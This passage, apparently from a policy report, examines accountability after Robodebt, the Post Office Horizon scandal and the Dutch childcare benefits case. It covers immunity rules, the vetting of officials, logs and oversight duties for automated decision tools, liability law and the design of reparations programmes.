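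Supporters of truth commissions often say that telling the truth heals individuals and communities. Jacobus Cilliers, Oeindrila Dube and Bilal Siddiqi tested this in *Reconciling after civil conflict increases social capital but decreases individual well-being* (2016). They worked with Fambul Tok, a Sierra Leonean organisation that arranges village ceremonies about the civil war of 1991 to 2002. Victims describe what happened to them in front of their neighbours, and perpetrators confess and ask for forgiveness, but nobody receives money or punishment.

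The researchers randomly chose which of 200 villages would hold the ceremonies first, then surveyed 2,383 people. Random choice matters because villages that volunteer for reconciliation may already be more forgiving. In some villages, they measured the effects both nine and 31 months after the ceremonies.

People in the villages that held ceremonies forgave perpetrators more and trusted former fighters more. They had more friends and contributed more to shared projects. They also had more depression and anxiety, and post-traumatic stress disorder was about a third more common. Both the benefits and the harm were still present at the second survey.

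The trial is strong evidence about brief village ceremonies without long-term psychological care, but weaker evidence about national commissions, where most people never testify. The benefits came from repairing relations between people who had to keep living together. A woman wrongly billed by the benefits department does not live near the caseworker, so a public confession would help her less, and describing the experience could still distress her.

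An inquiry can reduce that risk by letting people choose how to take part. The Horizon inquiry ran a confidential listening project for those who did not want to give evidence at a hearing, and 337 people had used it by the end of 2025 (Pilgrim, 2025, *End of year newsletter*).

### Truth and punishment in Robodebt

Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt, the debt scheme based on simple arithmetic, began in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. It could make officials answer questions and hand over documents. In July 2023 it concluded that the scheme was flawed from the start, and in a sealed section it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The six included Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, who led the Department of Human Services.

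The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first decided not to investigate the six people. An official watchdog criticised that decision because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of them. A deputy began an investigation in April 2025, and investigators took evidence from more than 40 witnesses in private. In March 2026 the commission found that two of the six, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four of corruption.

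It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal court.

How much a prosecutor loses in this way depends on the immunity rule. Suppose a commission compels a benefits manager to answer, and the manager admits deleting a report that one demand in ten was wrong. That answer leads investigators to the vendor's copy.

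| Rule | Can prosecutors use the manager's answer? | Can they use the vendor's copy? | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The witness may refuse to incriminate themselves | Yes, if the manager chose to answer | Yes | British public inquiries |
| Use immunity | No | Yes | Australian royal commissions |
| Use immunity that also covers evidence found through the answer | No | No, unless they found it independently | South Africa's commission |
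| Amnesty | No, because there can be no prosecution | No | Successful applicants in South Africa |

Compelling Withnell and Wilson to answer questions did not necessarily prevent their conviction, because police might not have been able to build a case without compulsion. Officials who knew that prosecutors could use their answers might well have said nothing, in which case there would have been no admissions to exclude and the public would know less. With compulsion, the public learned about conduct that nobody could punish.

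The standard of proof also matters. The National Anti-Corruption Commission needed only to be reasonably satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that corrupt conduct had occurred. The Royal Commission's wording was looser still. It found that Wilson had knowingly acted in a way that was "intended to mislead, and/or had the effect of misleading" the Ombudsman, and used the same phrase about Catherine Halbert, another senior official. The phrase covers two very different accusations, because an honest mistake can also mislead. The later investigation had to decide whether there was intent, and it cleared Halbert of corruption.

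Both corruption findings were about officials misleading other officials, not about the decision to average people's incomes. The anti-corruption commission said it was not its task to re-examine the whole scheme. The Royal Commission judged the scheme's design, but its findings carried no penalty.

An inquiry could reduce the conflict by starting with documents and with junior staff, who know how the procedure worked and seldom face prosecution. It could compel the few people whom prosecutors might charge only after police have had a chance to interview them under the ordinary rules, but the public would then wait longer for the testimony it most wants to hear.

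### The Horizon inquiry

Witnesses at Britain's Horizon inquiry, by contrast, could refuse to give incriminating answers, and prosecutors could use the answers they did give. Gareth Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the Post Office, asked the chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, to seek a promise that his testimony would not be used against him. Williams declined, and Jenkins testified for four days anyway. This kept prosecution possible, but witnesses whose answers can be used against them have a strong reason to say they remember little.

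The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has been thorough and very slow. The law firm Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report* reports 226 days of hearings, 298 witnesses and more than 270,000 documents. According to Pilgrim, the inquiry published 161,723 pages in 2025 alone. At two minutes a page, reading them would take one person about three years of full-time work.

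The first volume of the Post Office Horizon inquiry's report came out in July 2025, seven months after the hearings ended. It covered the human impact and compensation, and made 19 recommendations. It also concluded that the Post Office's leaders should have realised that Horizon had faults, yet "maintained the fiction" that its figures were never wrong (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). It left the question of who knew what, and when, to later volumes.

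In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said he had been too optimistic in expecting to finish the other five volumes within about a year. He must warn everyone he plans to criticise and consider their replies. By July 2026 he had sent warnings for only two of the five volumes, and he expected to need some months more. He plans to publish all five together because the events in them are so closely linked. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), which tracks the recommendations, listed no new volume as of its 13 October update, and none appears to have come out by early December.

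The delay also holds up criminal charges. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal, 2026), by a journalist who has followed the case for years, reports that the police are waiting for the final report before recommending any. The police investigation, Operation Olympos, was costing up to £750,000 a month by then. Detectives had warned that there would be no prosecutions for another five years unless the number of investigators nearly doubled.

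If the police wait for the inquiry's report before bringing charges, it won't be published during a trial, when criticism in it could influence the jury. The inquiry may also explain documents that the police have misread. But many victims are elderly, and memories fade. The case for waiting is weakest for a charge that depends on comparing an email with a sworn statement, because the police can already read the emails that the inquiry has published.

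### What an inquiry into AI would need

An inquiry into an AI tool would need letters, minutes and testimony, as these inquiries did, but also technical records, several of which may exist only at the vendor. For the benefits department, the main technical records would be:

| Evidence | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Logs of inputs and outputs | What the tool had on file about a claimant, and what score it gave that day |
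| Logs of what staff opened | Whether the caseworker looked at the payslips, and for how long |
| Model version and settings | Whether the tool under examination is the one that produced the score |
| Prompts, if the tool is a language model | What the department or vendor had told it to do |
| Procurement records | What error rate the vendor disclosed, and what the department asked for |
| The vendor's test results and customer complaints | Who knew about the errors, and when |

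Logs of what staff opened would help most in judging the people who gave approval. In the Minab case, a record of the satellite images officers viewed would show whether anyone had checked the building.

A model's version matters because vendors often replace models. If the vendor updated the tool in June, a test in December reveals little about demands sent in March. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model recommends billing a claimant in ten out of 100 repeat runs. An investigator who ran it only once would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such recommendation and might wrongly conclude that the caseworker had invented it. Asking the model to explain its old answer helps little, because the new explanation may be plausible but wrong.

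An inquiry that has a model's answer but not the prompt cannot tell whether the model made a mistake or did what somebody asked. The Ombudsman faced a similar problem with Robodebt, although that scheme involved no AI. The Royal Commission found that officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice but withheld the instructions to the lawyers who wrote it. Those instructions would have shown that the advice concerned essentially the scheme that the government later introduced.

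Good logs would also let an inquiry estimate harm without reading every file. If it drew 400 of the department's 20,000 demands at random and found 40 mistaken ones, it could estimate the error rate at 10 per cent, give or take about three percentage points. At half an hour a file, reviewing the sample would take 200 hours instead of the 10,000 needed for every file.

Getting these records from vendors may be the hardest part. If a company claims trade secrecy, an inquiry can examine the material in private. Compelling a company based abroad is harder. Even a cooperative organisation can cause long delays. In July 2023 the Horizon inquiry had to postpone Jenkins's evidence because the Post Office had produced thousands of relevant documents at the last minute.

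Records can also disappear before an inquiry begins. According to USIP, South African officials destroyed huge quantities of records between 1990 and 1994, and the intelligence agency was still destroying them in 1996. With AI, records can be lost without anyone intending a cover-up, because a system may delete its logs automatically after 90 days or a vendor may retire an old model to save money. Before calling its first witness, an inquiry should therefore order the department and the vendor to preserve everything.

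## Changing institutions and fixing responsibility in advance

After an inquiry reports, the government still has to decide whether the people criticised in the report should keep their jobs, and how to change the institution so that their successors do not repeat what they did.

### Vetting by conduct, by disclosure and by rank

New governments that inherit the old regime's officials have vetted them in three main ways: reviewing them individually, asking them to disclose their past and punishing those who lied, or removing everyone above a certain rank.

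After the war of 1992 to 1995, Bosnia had about 44,000 police, many of them former soldiers and paramilitaries, and some suspected of ethnic violence. Layoffs cut the number by about half, and a United Nations police mission then reviewed each remaining officer individually. *On a Possible Solution to the Issue of Decertification of Police Officers* (2005), an opinion by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, lists the criteria. Officers needed valid school certificates and a completed training course, and could not be living illegally in someone else's home. They failed if they had a pattern of abuses or lied on the form. Those who failed could never work for the police again.

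The UN told the Venice Commission that it had certified 16,762 officers and rejected 598. *On Mount Olympus* (2007), a report by the think tank European Stability Initiative, counts 793 rejected out of some 18,000, including at least 150 whose cases the mission had not finished when it closed. Few officers were rejected for their war records. IWPR, which reports on countries in conflict, puts the number at about 64.

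UN staff decided these cases in private. Rejected officers got a letter that usually did not mention the evidence. From 2002 they could ask other UN staff to review the decision, but they could not see the file or attend the review. Husein Ramic, a border police officer, learned that he had failed when his employer dismissed him in April 2003, four months after the mission had left. Bosnian courts could not overturn the decisions. In 2007 the Security Council let barred officers apply for police jobs again, but ESI (2008) describes 45 of them on hunger strike a year later, most still without other work.

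With this many cases, even reviewers who judged 99 per cent of the suitable officers correctly would have wrongly barred about 170 people, more than a fifth of the 793. A hearing would help protect officers from such mistakes, because an officer who can see the evidence can point out that it concerns somebody else.

GSDRC, a research service on governance, contrasts Bosnia's police review with its reappointment of judges and prosecutors to nearly 1,000 posts between 2002 and 2004. Police officers kept their jobs unless reviewers found something against them, whereas sitting judges had to compete with other applicants for their own posts. Reappointment makes it easier to remove people who are widely suspected of wrongdoing but cannot be convicted. It also makes it easier to remove judges for political reasons.

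Poland relied on disclosure when it began lustration, the term for vetting after communist rule. A 1997 law required more than 20,000 people, all senior officials or candidates for high office, to declare whether they had worked for the communist security services or secretly helped them. Those who admitted it faced no legal penalty, although voters could hold it against them. Anyone who lied was barred from such posts for ten years.

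The evidence came from the secret police's archives, and officers had sometimes exaggerated how many informers they had. Accused people could read the classified files but could not take away copies or notes, and in 2007 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this had made one politician's trial unfair. The same year, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down much of a new law that would have extended the declarations to about 700,000 people, including journalists and academics.

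In May 2003 the American-led occupation authority in Iraq removed people from public jobs by rank. It dismissed everyone in the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party. It also dismissed full party members of any rank who worked in the top three layers of management at ministries, universities and hospitals. Estimates of how many people lost their jobs range from about 20,000 to 100,000. Many teachers and doctors had joined the party because promotion depended on it, and schools and hospitals lost experienced staff they could not quickly replace.

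A week later the occupation authority disbanded the army, and some of its officers joined the insurgency. The two orders came so close together that nobody can say how much of the violence each one caused. The purge also outlasted the emergency. In 2010 the body that had taken over the purge barred about 500 candidates from a parliamentary election, which many Sunni Arabs saw as an attack on their parties.

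The benefits department could use any of these methods. Suppose 20 of its 100 senior staff knew how often the tool was wrong and concealed it. Eight of those 20 are among the department's 20 highest-ranking staff. An individual review would catch 80 per cent of those who concealed the errors and wrongly condemn 5 per cent of the others. If the department asked for declarations instead, ten people would admit what they did, and it would catch six of the ten who lied.

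| Method | Concealers removed | Others removed | Concealers who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the 20 highest-ranking | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Individual review | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Declarations | 6 | 0 | 14, of whom 10 have admitted it |

Individual review does best on these invented figures, but it takes the longest and needs good records. Removal by rank needs only a staff list. It can be reasonable when an institution urgently needs new leaders, and a minister who resigns over a department's mistakes accepts the same principle, that people can lose a post because of the position they held. But rank is not evidence of what a person did, so removal by rank should not carry a lifetime ban or a presumption of guilt. Those penalties require a finding about the individual's conduct and a chance to answer it.

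### The Robodebt conduct findings

Australia reviewed the conduct of individual officials after Robodebt, the debt scheme based on simple arithmetic. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) covers 16 current and former officials. Reviewers found that 12 of them had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The commission named only two, both former heads of the Department of Human Services. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports 12 breaches by Kathryn Campbell and 13 by Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell and raised doubts about the scheme's legality in 2018.

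The total of 97 breaches probably overstates the number of separate failings. Reviewers recorded 42 breaches of the duty to act with care and diligence, and 38 of the duty to uphold the service's values and reputation. In nine of the 12 cases they recorded the same number of each, which suggests that they often counted one act under both headings. Of the other 17 breaches, ten were of the duty to behave honestly and with integrity, and seven were of the rule against giving false or misleading information.

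The code covered conduct that the corruption findings did not, because reviewers did not have to prove intent. An official who believed that averaging was lawful could still breach the code by failing to check. A conduct code is therefore better suited than criminal law to harm caused by many careless decisions.

Despite this, only four people received a sanction. The recommended penalties were two demotions, one pay cut, three fines and five reprimands, with some people receiving more than one. One official retired before the penalty took effect.

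There were so few sanctions mainly because most of the 12 had already left, and Australian law doesn't let anyone sanction a former public servant for breaching the code. People who have left have to disclose the finding only if they are asked when applying for public service work, including as contractors or consultants, in the following five years. The commission says that in several cases it might well have recommended dismissal if the person had still been employed, so an official who expected to be dismissed was better off resigning.

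Delay made this worse because some of the conduct was ten years old by the time reviewers considered it, and people had had years to retire or change jobs. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 because it was unclear whether the commissioner could judge former agency heads. Officials had not always kept records of important conversations, so reviewers could not confirm some of what they heard. The commission also regards sanctions as a way to improve future conduct and restore confidence, not as punishment, so it has little reason to pursue people who have left.

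Parliament could close this gap by letting the commissioner bar former officials from public employment and government contracts for a fixed period, just as doctors can lose their licence for misconduct in a job they have since left. The strongest objection is that former officials facing a ban years later would struggle to defend themselves without access to old files, a problem some of the 16 officials had. Giving them a right to obtain those files would address this objection.

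Reviewers repeatedly saw very senior officials blame colleagues, superiors and junior staff. One person under investigation had received an average of 4,000 emails a month, or about 190 per working day. Junior staff sometimes forwarded an important document without saying why it mattered, and took silence as approval. A senior official could therefore approve something without having read it, and each side could later blame the other.

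### Naming a responsible manager

Britain tried to prevent such disputes in banking after the 2008 financial crisis, when senior bankers escaped blame by saying that they did not know or that a committee had decided. Since 2016, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required each of a bank's top managers to have the regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map of these responsibilities, which should assign every important area to someone. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, even if the manager has since left.

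A named manager can easily become a scapegoat. Porter and colleagues point out that a duty attached to a person's role does not by itself make them liable or blameworthy when something goes wrong. The test of reasonable steps is meant to protect managers from being scapegoated. Parliament originally passed a rule requiring managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but changed the law before the rule took effect, so the regulator now has to prove that they did not.

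The case most similar to harm caused by a chain of people's decisions involved ordinary software. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved about five million customers' records to a new computer system run by a supplier, and many of them could not use their accounts properly. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier was ready. Abarca could otherwise have said that the supplier had confirmed its readiness and the board had approved the move, but the UK's Senior Managers Regime made him responsible for testing what the supplier said.

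Regulators have penalised only a handful of senior managers in ten years. The best known of the other cases is that of Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, whom they fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The small number could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators struggle to prove their cases. Most firms in a survey the regulator published in 2020 said that the regime had improved behaviour, but people who need a regulator's approval have good reason to give it favourable answers.

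Requiring a named official to certify that income averaging was lawful would have changed the step at which Robodebt went to Cabinet. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, but the Department of Social Services held the 2014 legal advice, so neither had to answer alone for whether averaging was lawful. The certifying official would have had to get the advice and deal with it, or sign without it. Someone prepared to mislead colleagues might have signed anyway, but prosecutors would then have had one person's false statement as evidence.

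### Logs, candour and the power to stop a system

A decision log records what a tool recommended, what information it used and what people did next. In the Dutch childcare benefits case, a log of the inputs that raised each score would have let the official opening a high-risk file, or a judge hearing the parent's appeal, see that nationality had counted against the family. The log would not have changed the all-or-nothing repayment rule.

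Logs are useful only if they still exist when investigators need them. Robodebt's conduct reviews ended nine years after the scheme began, and the British inquiry into Horizon, the Post Office's ordinary accounting software, examined events more than twenty years old. An agency that demands payslips from seven years ago, as the agency running Robodebt did, can reasonably be expected to keep its own records for at least as long. Detailed logs of benefit claims also put privacy at risk, so the agency would need to restrict who can read them.

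A duty of candour requires officials to volunteer relevant information to an investigator, including what the investigator does not know to ask for. Australia's code of conduct already forbade misleading answers, but officials breached that rule seven times, so the prohibition was not enough. During the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of Robodebt, officials withheld instructions to lawyers. A duty of candour would have obliged them to hand those instructions over, and the scheme might have ended more than two years earlier.

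Britain's Public Office (Accountability) Bill would require public bodies and officials to help inquiries, inquests and similar investigations, with up to two years in prison for those who deliberately or recklessly fail to. Campaigners call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium disaster that killed 97 Liverpool supporters and for which police falsely blamed the crowd. The government introduced the bill in September 2025 but postponed its remaining House of Commons debates in January 2026, after bereaved families objected to how the duty to help investigations would apply to the intelligence services.

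The bill would help inquiries more than defendants, because it concerns what officials tell investigators, not what a prosecutor tells a court. Existing rules already required the Post Office to disclose Horizon's bugs at a subpostmaster's trial, and the bill would not by itself have made it do so. Officials also may not always comply with the bill. English hospitals have had a duty since 2014 to tell patients when care has seriously harmed them, but many patients and staff told a later government review that hospitals often did not comply.

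The power to stop a system would have mattered most at the 2010 meeting where Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed one of Horizon's bugs. If one person there had been entitled to suspend every prosecution based on Horizon until independent engineers had examined the system, the Post Office would have had to justify restarting them. Instead, it kept prosecuting for about three more years without anyone having to decide to continue.

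Stopping a system also has drawbacks, but they are often smaller than they look. If the benefits department paused its demands for a week, it would delay about 385 of the 20,000 it sends in a year. About 38 of those delayed would be mistaken, and the department could collect on the other 347 or so later. The decision is harder when an interruption can injure people, as with a system that dispatches ambulances. The person with the power to stop such a system needs a safe alternative to switch to. Anyone with the power to stop a system, whatever it does, also needs protection from dismissal for using that power.

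National governments may also lack the power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report on the most advanced AI models, identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules. They include the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, inadequate redress for people it harms, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

### Current law on oversight and liability

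The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring what an approver needs. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not mention time, which Cigna's doctors most obviously lacked, although a regulator could treat it as part of support. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is far too short for a scandal that takes years to emerge.

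These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding on public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but it leaves people assessed by these systems unprotected by the duties until then.

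Even in full force, the Act would cover only one of the four scandals, the Dutch case, whose risk model would count as high-risk. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would not cover Robodebt's division by 26 and almost certainly would not cover Horizon. It also excludes military systems, including the targeting software used in the campaign that hit the school in Minab. A law on automated decisions, whatever technology produced them, would have covered all three civil cases.

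Australia has been considering a law of that broader kind. The Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government, with a clear way to challenge them and a body to monitor them. According to the Australian Government's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, ministers accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on the framework in November 2024.

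From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with software and what personal information the software uses. This would have done little for Robodebt's victims, who knew that the department had compared their records with the tax office's but needed somebody to explain the income averaging. Government agencies must also name officials accountable for their use of AI, but that policy may not apply to simple arithmetic such as Robodebt's averaging.

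People who have been harmed need a way to claim compensation, and European law on this has become weaker in some ways and stronger in others. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. This would have helped claimants who cannot see inside the system. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025 because member states and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it, and the law firm Ashurst (2026) lists it as scrapped.

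The revised Product Liability Directive remains in force and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, including software such as AI. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

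However, the directive lets people claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, and not for purely financial loss. A Dutch parent who wrongly had to repay €12,000 could not use it to recover the money, but might be able to claim for a depressive illness that a defective tool had caused. The directive is therefore much more useful for harm from a faulty medical device than from a faulty debt system.

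### Whether developers can pass liability to deployers

Most of these rules let developers and deployers decide between themselves who finally pays. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of British MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026. The report concludes that powerful technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Deployers are often smaller, know less about the technology and are less able to prevent harm. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that existing British law applies mainly when somebody puts a system to use, and that regulators cannot test systems before release.

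The committee wants a new law that gives every organisation in the supply chain duties that depend on its role and the seriousness of the risk. The riskiest systems would need approval before use. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a new regulator could take systems off the market. The committee also says that having a human in the loop does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement.

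Technology companies reply that responsibility should depend on control. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that "responsibility follows meaningful control" (transcript of *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). On this view, assigning responsibility means finding out whether a mistake arose in the model, in its deployment, on a platform or through a malicious user. Rob Sherman of Meta would not say what the law should be, but thought a court would have to consider who was best placed to prevent the harm.

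There is a good argument against making developers pay for everything. The vendor in the benefits example did not choose the cut-off of 70 or decide that a high score justified a demand for money. A company that releases a model for anyone to download has even less control over how people use it. If the law held such companies liable for every use, they might stop supplying small organisations, or charge them for risks that users had created.

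But the argument does not justify the contracts the committee criticises, because they assign liability according to bargaining power, which may have little to do with control. Suppose the 2,000 wrongly billed claimants lost £1,000 each, and the vendor's contract caps its liability at its annual fee of £200,000. Even if the vendor's careless testing caused every mistake, the department would bear £1.8 million of the £2 million loss. The vendor controlled the testing, so by Microsoft's own principle it should pay much more.

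The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. According to Freshfields (2026), it concluded that English law can generally deal with such harms. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* explains that the taskforce expects contracts to remain the main way of dividing the risk, and that people without a contract would probably sue for negligence. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) adds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not have foreseen.

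The taskforce and the committee can both be right, because a court can apply familiar principles to an AI system without giving most victims a practical remedy. English negligence law generally does not compensate people for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on responsibility towards them. A claimant who has never dealt with the vendor would struggle to show this. The claimant would also have to prove what was wrong with the tool, which might cost more than the £1,000 at stake.

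A modest reform would leave companies free to negotiate price and most risks, but forbid them to pass on liability for things that only they control. A vendor could not avoid paying for harm caused by its own careless testing, and a department could not blame the vendor for a cut-off that the department had chosen. English law already has a model. Since 1977, it has barred businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence, and has allowed many of their other exclusions only if they are reasonable. Courts seldom call a term unreasonable when both sides are large organisations with lawyers, so a specific rule for AI suppliers would block some terms that courts now usually uphold.

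The British government has not said whether it will legislate on any of this. It had two months to answer the human rights committee and had made no commitments when that period ended in November, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

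## Reparations and who pays for them

Few people in these scandals could have recovered their losses by suing individually. Lawyers cost more than a typical claim is worth, and courts would need decades to hear hundreds of thousands of cases one by one. A government that accepts responsibility for mass harm therefore usually sets up a claims programme, which decides many similar cases under standard rules.

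Victims can receive more than money. *Approaches to Reparations from Africa and Europe* (Christmas and Castellanos Forero, 2026) lists the five forms of reparation in the United Nations' principles: restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction (which includes apologies) and guarantees of non-repetition. The benefits department would be making restitution if it refunded a debt that a claimant never owed, and it would be adding compensation if it also paid for the flat the claimant lost because of the debt.

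### How a mass claims programme works

The organisers of reparations first decide who is eligible. The benefits department could limit payments to people who paid a mistaken demand, but that would exclude someone who never paid and fell ill while the collection agency pursued them. The department must also choose between finding people in its own records and waiting for them to apply. Applications miss people who have moved, died, or lost trust in the department.

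A court would usually require evidence that makes the loss and its cause more likely than not. A claims programme can accept a lower standard of proof, which means paying some people who lost nothing in order to refuse fewer people who did. After ten years many claimants have thrown away their payslips, while the organisation that harmed them may still have its files. *Business Involvement in Reparations and Transitional Justice* (Baldi, 2026) describes a tribunal for Holocaust-era Swiss bank accounts that could presume that documents the banks had lost or destroyed would have supported the claimant. A programme for victims of an AI tool could apply the same presumption to a vendor that had deleted its logs.

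The organisers can then pay everyone a fixed sum, assess each loss individually, or let claimants choose. Suppose 1,800 of the department's 2,000 victims lost £500 each and the other 200 lost £5,500 each. Their losses total £2 million, and assessing each claim costs £800.

| Method | Paid to victims | Cost of assessment | Total | Victims who get less than they lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 for everyone | £2 million | Almost nothing | £2 million | 200, by £4,500 each |
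| Individual assessment for everyone | £2 million | £1.6 million | £3.6 million | None |
| A choice between the two | £2.9 million | £160,000 | £3.06 million | None |

Offering a choice costs less than assessing everyone because overpaying a small claim by £500 is cheaper than spending £800 to find out its exact value. It also gets money to most people sooner. But the 200 people with large losses still have to prove them, and someone who is ill or in debt may take the £1,000 because they can't wait.

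Claimants also need a way to appeal to someone who did not make the first decision. If an appeal can reduce an award, people with a modest offer will be afraid to appeal.

If the programme has a fixed fund, extra claims reduce what each victim receives. For example, if the department set aside £2 million for payments of £1,000 and 3,000 people turned out to be eligible, each would get £667. With an open-ended budget, whoever funds the programme would cover the extra £1 million.

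### Four programmes after war and repression

The United Nations Compensation Commission paid for losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. It received about 2.7 million claims and awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants. Claimants could not appeal. People who had fled Iraq or Kuwait could get a fixed sum, usually between $2,500 and $4,000, with simple proof that they had left. Staff matched their claims against travel records by computer. Companies and governments had to document their losses in detail.

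The commission handled individuals' claims first and paid most of them within about ten years, but the last payment, to Kuwait's state oil company, came in January 2022. Iraq funded the payments through a levy on its oil exports, which took 30 per cent of the revenue for several years. Ordinary Iraqis, who had not chosen the invasion and were living under sanctions, bore much of that cost.

Germany's programme to compensate forced labourers began 55 years after the war. According to Baldi, the German government and German companies each paid half of a DM 10 billion fund, about $5 billion, after survivors sued companies in American courts. Survivors held in the harshest conditions could receive DM 15,000, and other forced labourers DM 5,000. Seven partner organisations handled the claims and accepted evidence other than documents. Because the fund was fixed, they paid in two instalments and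 held back the second until they knew how many people were eligible. By 2007 about 1.66 million people had received some €4.4 billion.

Compensation for forced labour came so late that most of the people whom German companies had exploited got nothing. Their families got nothing either, because heirs could generally claim only if the victim had died on or after 16 February 1999.

South Africa took a narrower approach and paid only victims its truth commission had already identified. The commission had recommended paying each victim roughly R17,000 to R23,000 a year for six years. In 2003, five years after the commission's main report, the government instead made a single payment of R30,000, then about $4,000, to each of about 17,000 people. Restricting payment to identified victims made proof simple, but it excluded people who had missed the deadline for testifying or had been too afraid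 to come forward. The reparations fund still held more than R1 billion years later, so lack of money does not explain the exclusion.

Colombia did the opposite and admitted almost everyone. Under a 2011 law, victims of the armed conflict apply to join a national register, and officials must presume they are acting in good faith. The register now lists around ten million people, about a fifth of the population. Baldi puts the number recognised as displaced from their homes at 9,092,803. Victims of the most serious harms are entitled to up to 40 times the monthly minimum wage, but after more than a decade the state had paid well under a quarter of those registered. Even at 200,000 payments a year, compensating nine million people would take 45 years.

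| Programme | Who received or can receive money | Usual sum for an individual | Who paid | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | About 1.5 million claimants, including companies and governments | $2,500 to $4,000 for people who fled, more for larger losses | Iraq | Up to about 10 years for most individuals, 31 for the last company |
| German forced labour | About 1.66 million people | DM 5,000 or DM 15,000 | The state and companies, half each | At least 55 years |
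| South Africa | About 17,000 people | R30,000 | The state, with some donations | 5 years after the commission's main report |
| Colombia | Around 10 million registered, most of them unpaid | Up to 40 monthly minimum wages | The state | Decades for many |

Colombia's register is valuable in itself because it officially recognises people whom the state had ignored. But promising them money along with recognition can create a new grievance if the money never arrives. The South African government kept its much smaller promise to the people on its list by refusing to consider anyone else.

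### Compensation for Robodebt, childcare benefits and Horizon

The three civil scandals harmed fewer people, in richer countries, and the organisations responsible had detailed records. Even so, their reparations programmes differed greatly in how much they required of victims.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | People billed on the basis of averaged income | Parents whom the authority treated unfairly or too harshly | Subpostmasters with shortfalls, convictions or both |
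| Proof | None for a refund, because the department had the payment records | A light first test, then fuller evidence for larger losses | Evidence of shortfalls, with more for assessed claims |
| Sum | A refund, plus a share of two settlements | €30,000, or more after assessment | £75,000 for shortfalls or £600,000 for convictions, or individual assessment |
| Appeal | A court supervised the settlements | Formal objection, then the courts | Dispute process and, since 2025, a separate appeal |
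| Funding | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Taxpayers so far |

Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic, was the easiest to put right. The Australian government refunded about A$751 million, and most people did not have to apply. The first class action added A$112 million, less than A$300 for each person who had paid. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, or about A$1,100 each if shared equally among the 433,000 people who had received unlawful demands. Together the refunds and settlements come to more than A$1.3 billion, not counting cancelled debts.

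In the Dutch case, the government promised €30,000 to every parent who passed the first test, even those who had lost much less. Paying that to the roughly 40,000 recognised victims takes at least €1.2 billion. Nearly 70,000 people applied, and checking them all slowed help for the families who had lost the most. Those families needed individual assessments, which often took years. The state also took over many victims' private debts and paid their children, and the expected total cost grew to several billion euros. A large fixed sum gets money out quickly, but it attracts many applicants with small losses, who take up staff time that people with large losses also need.

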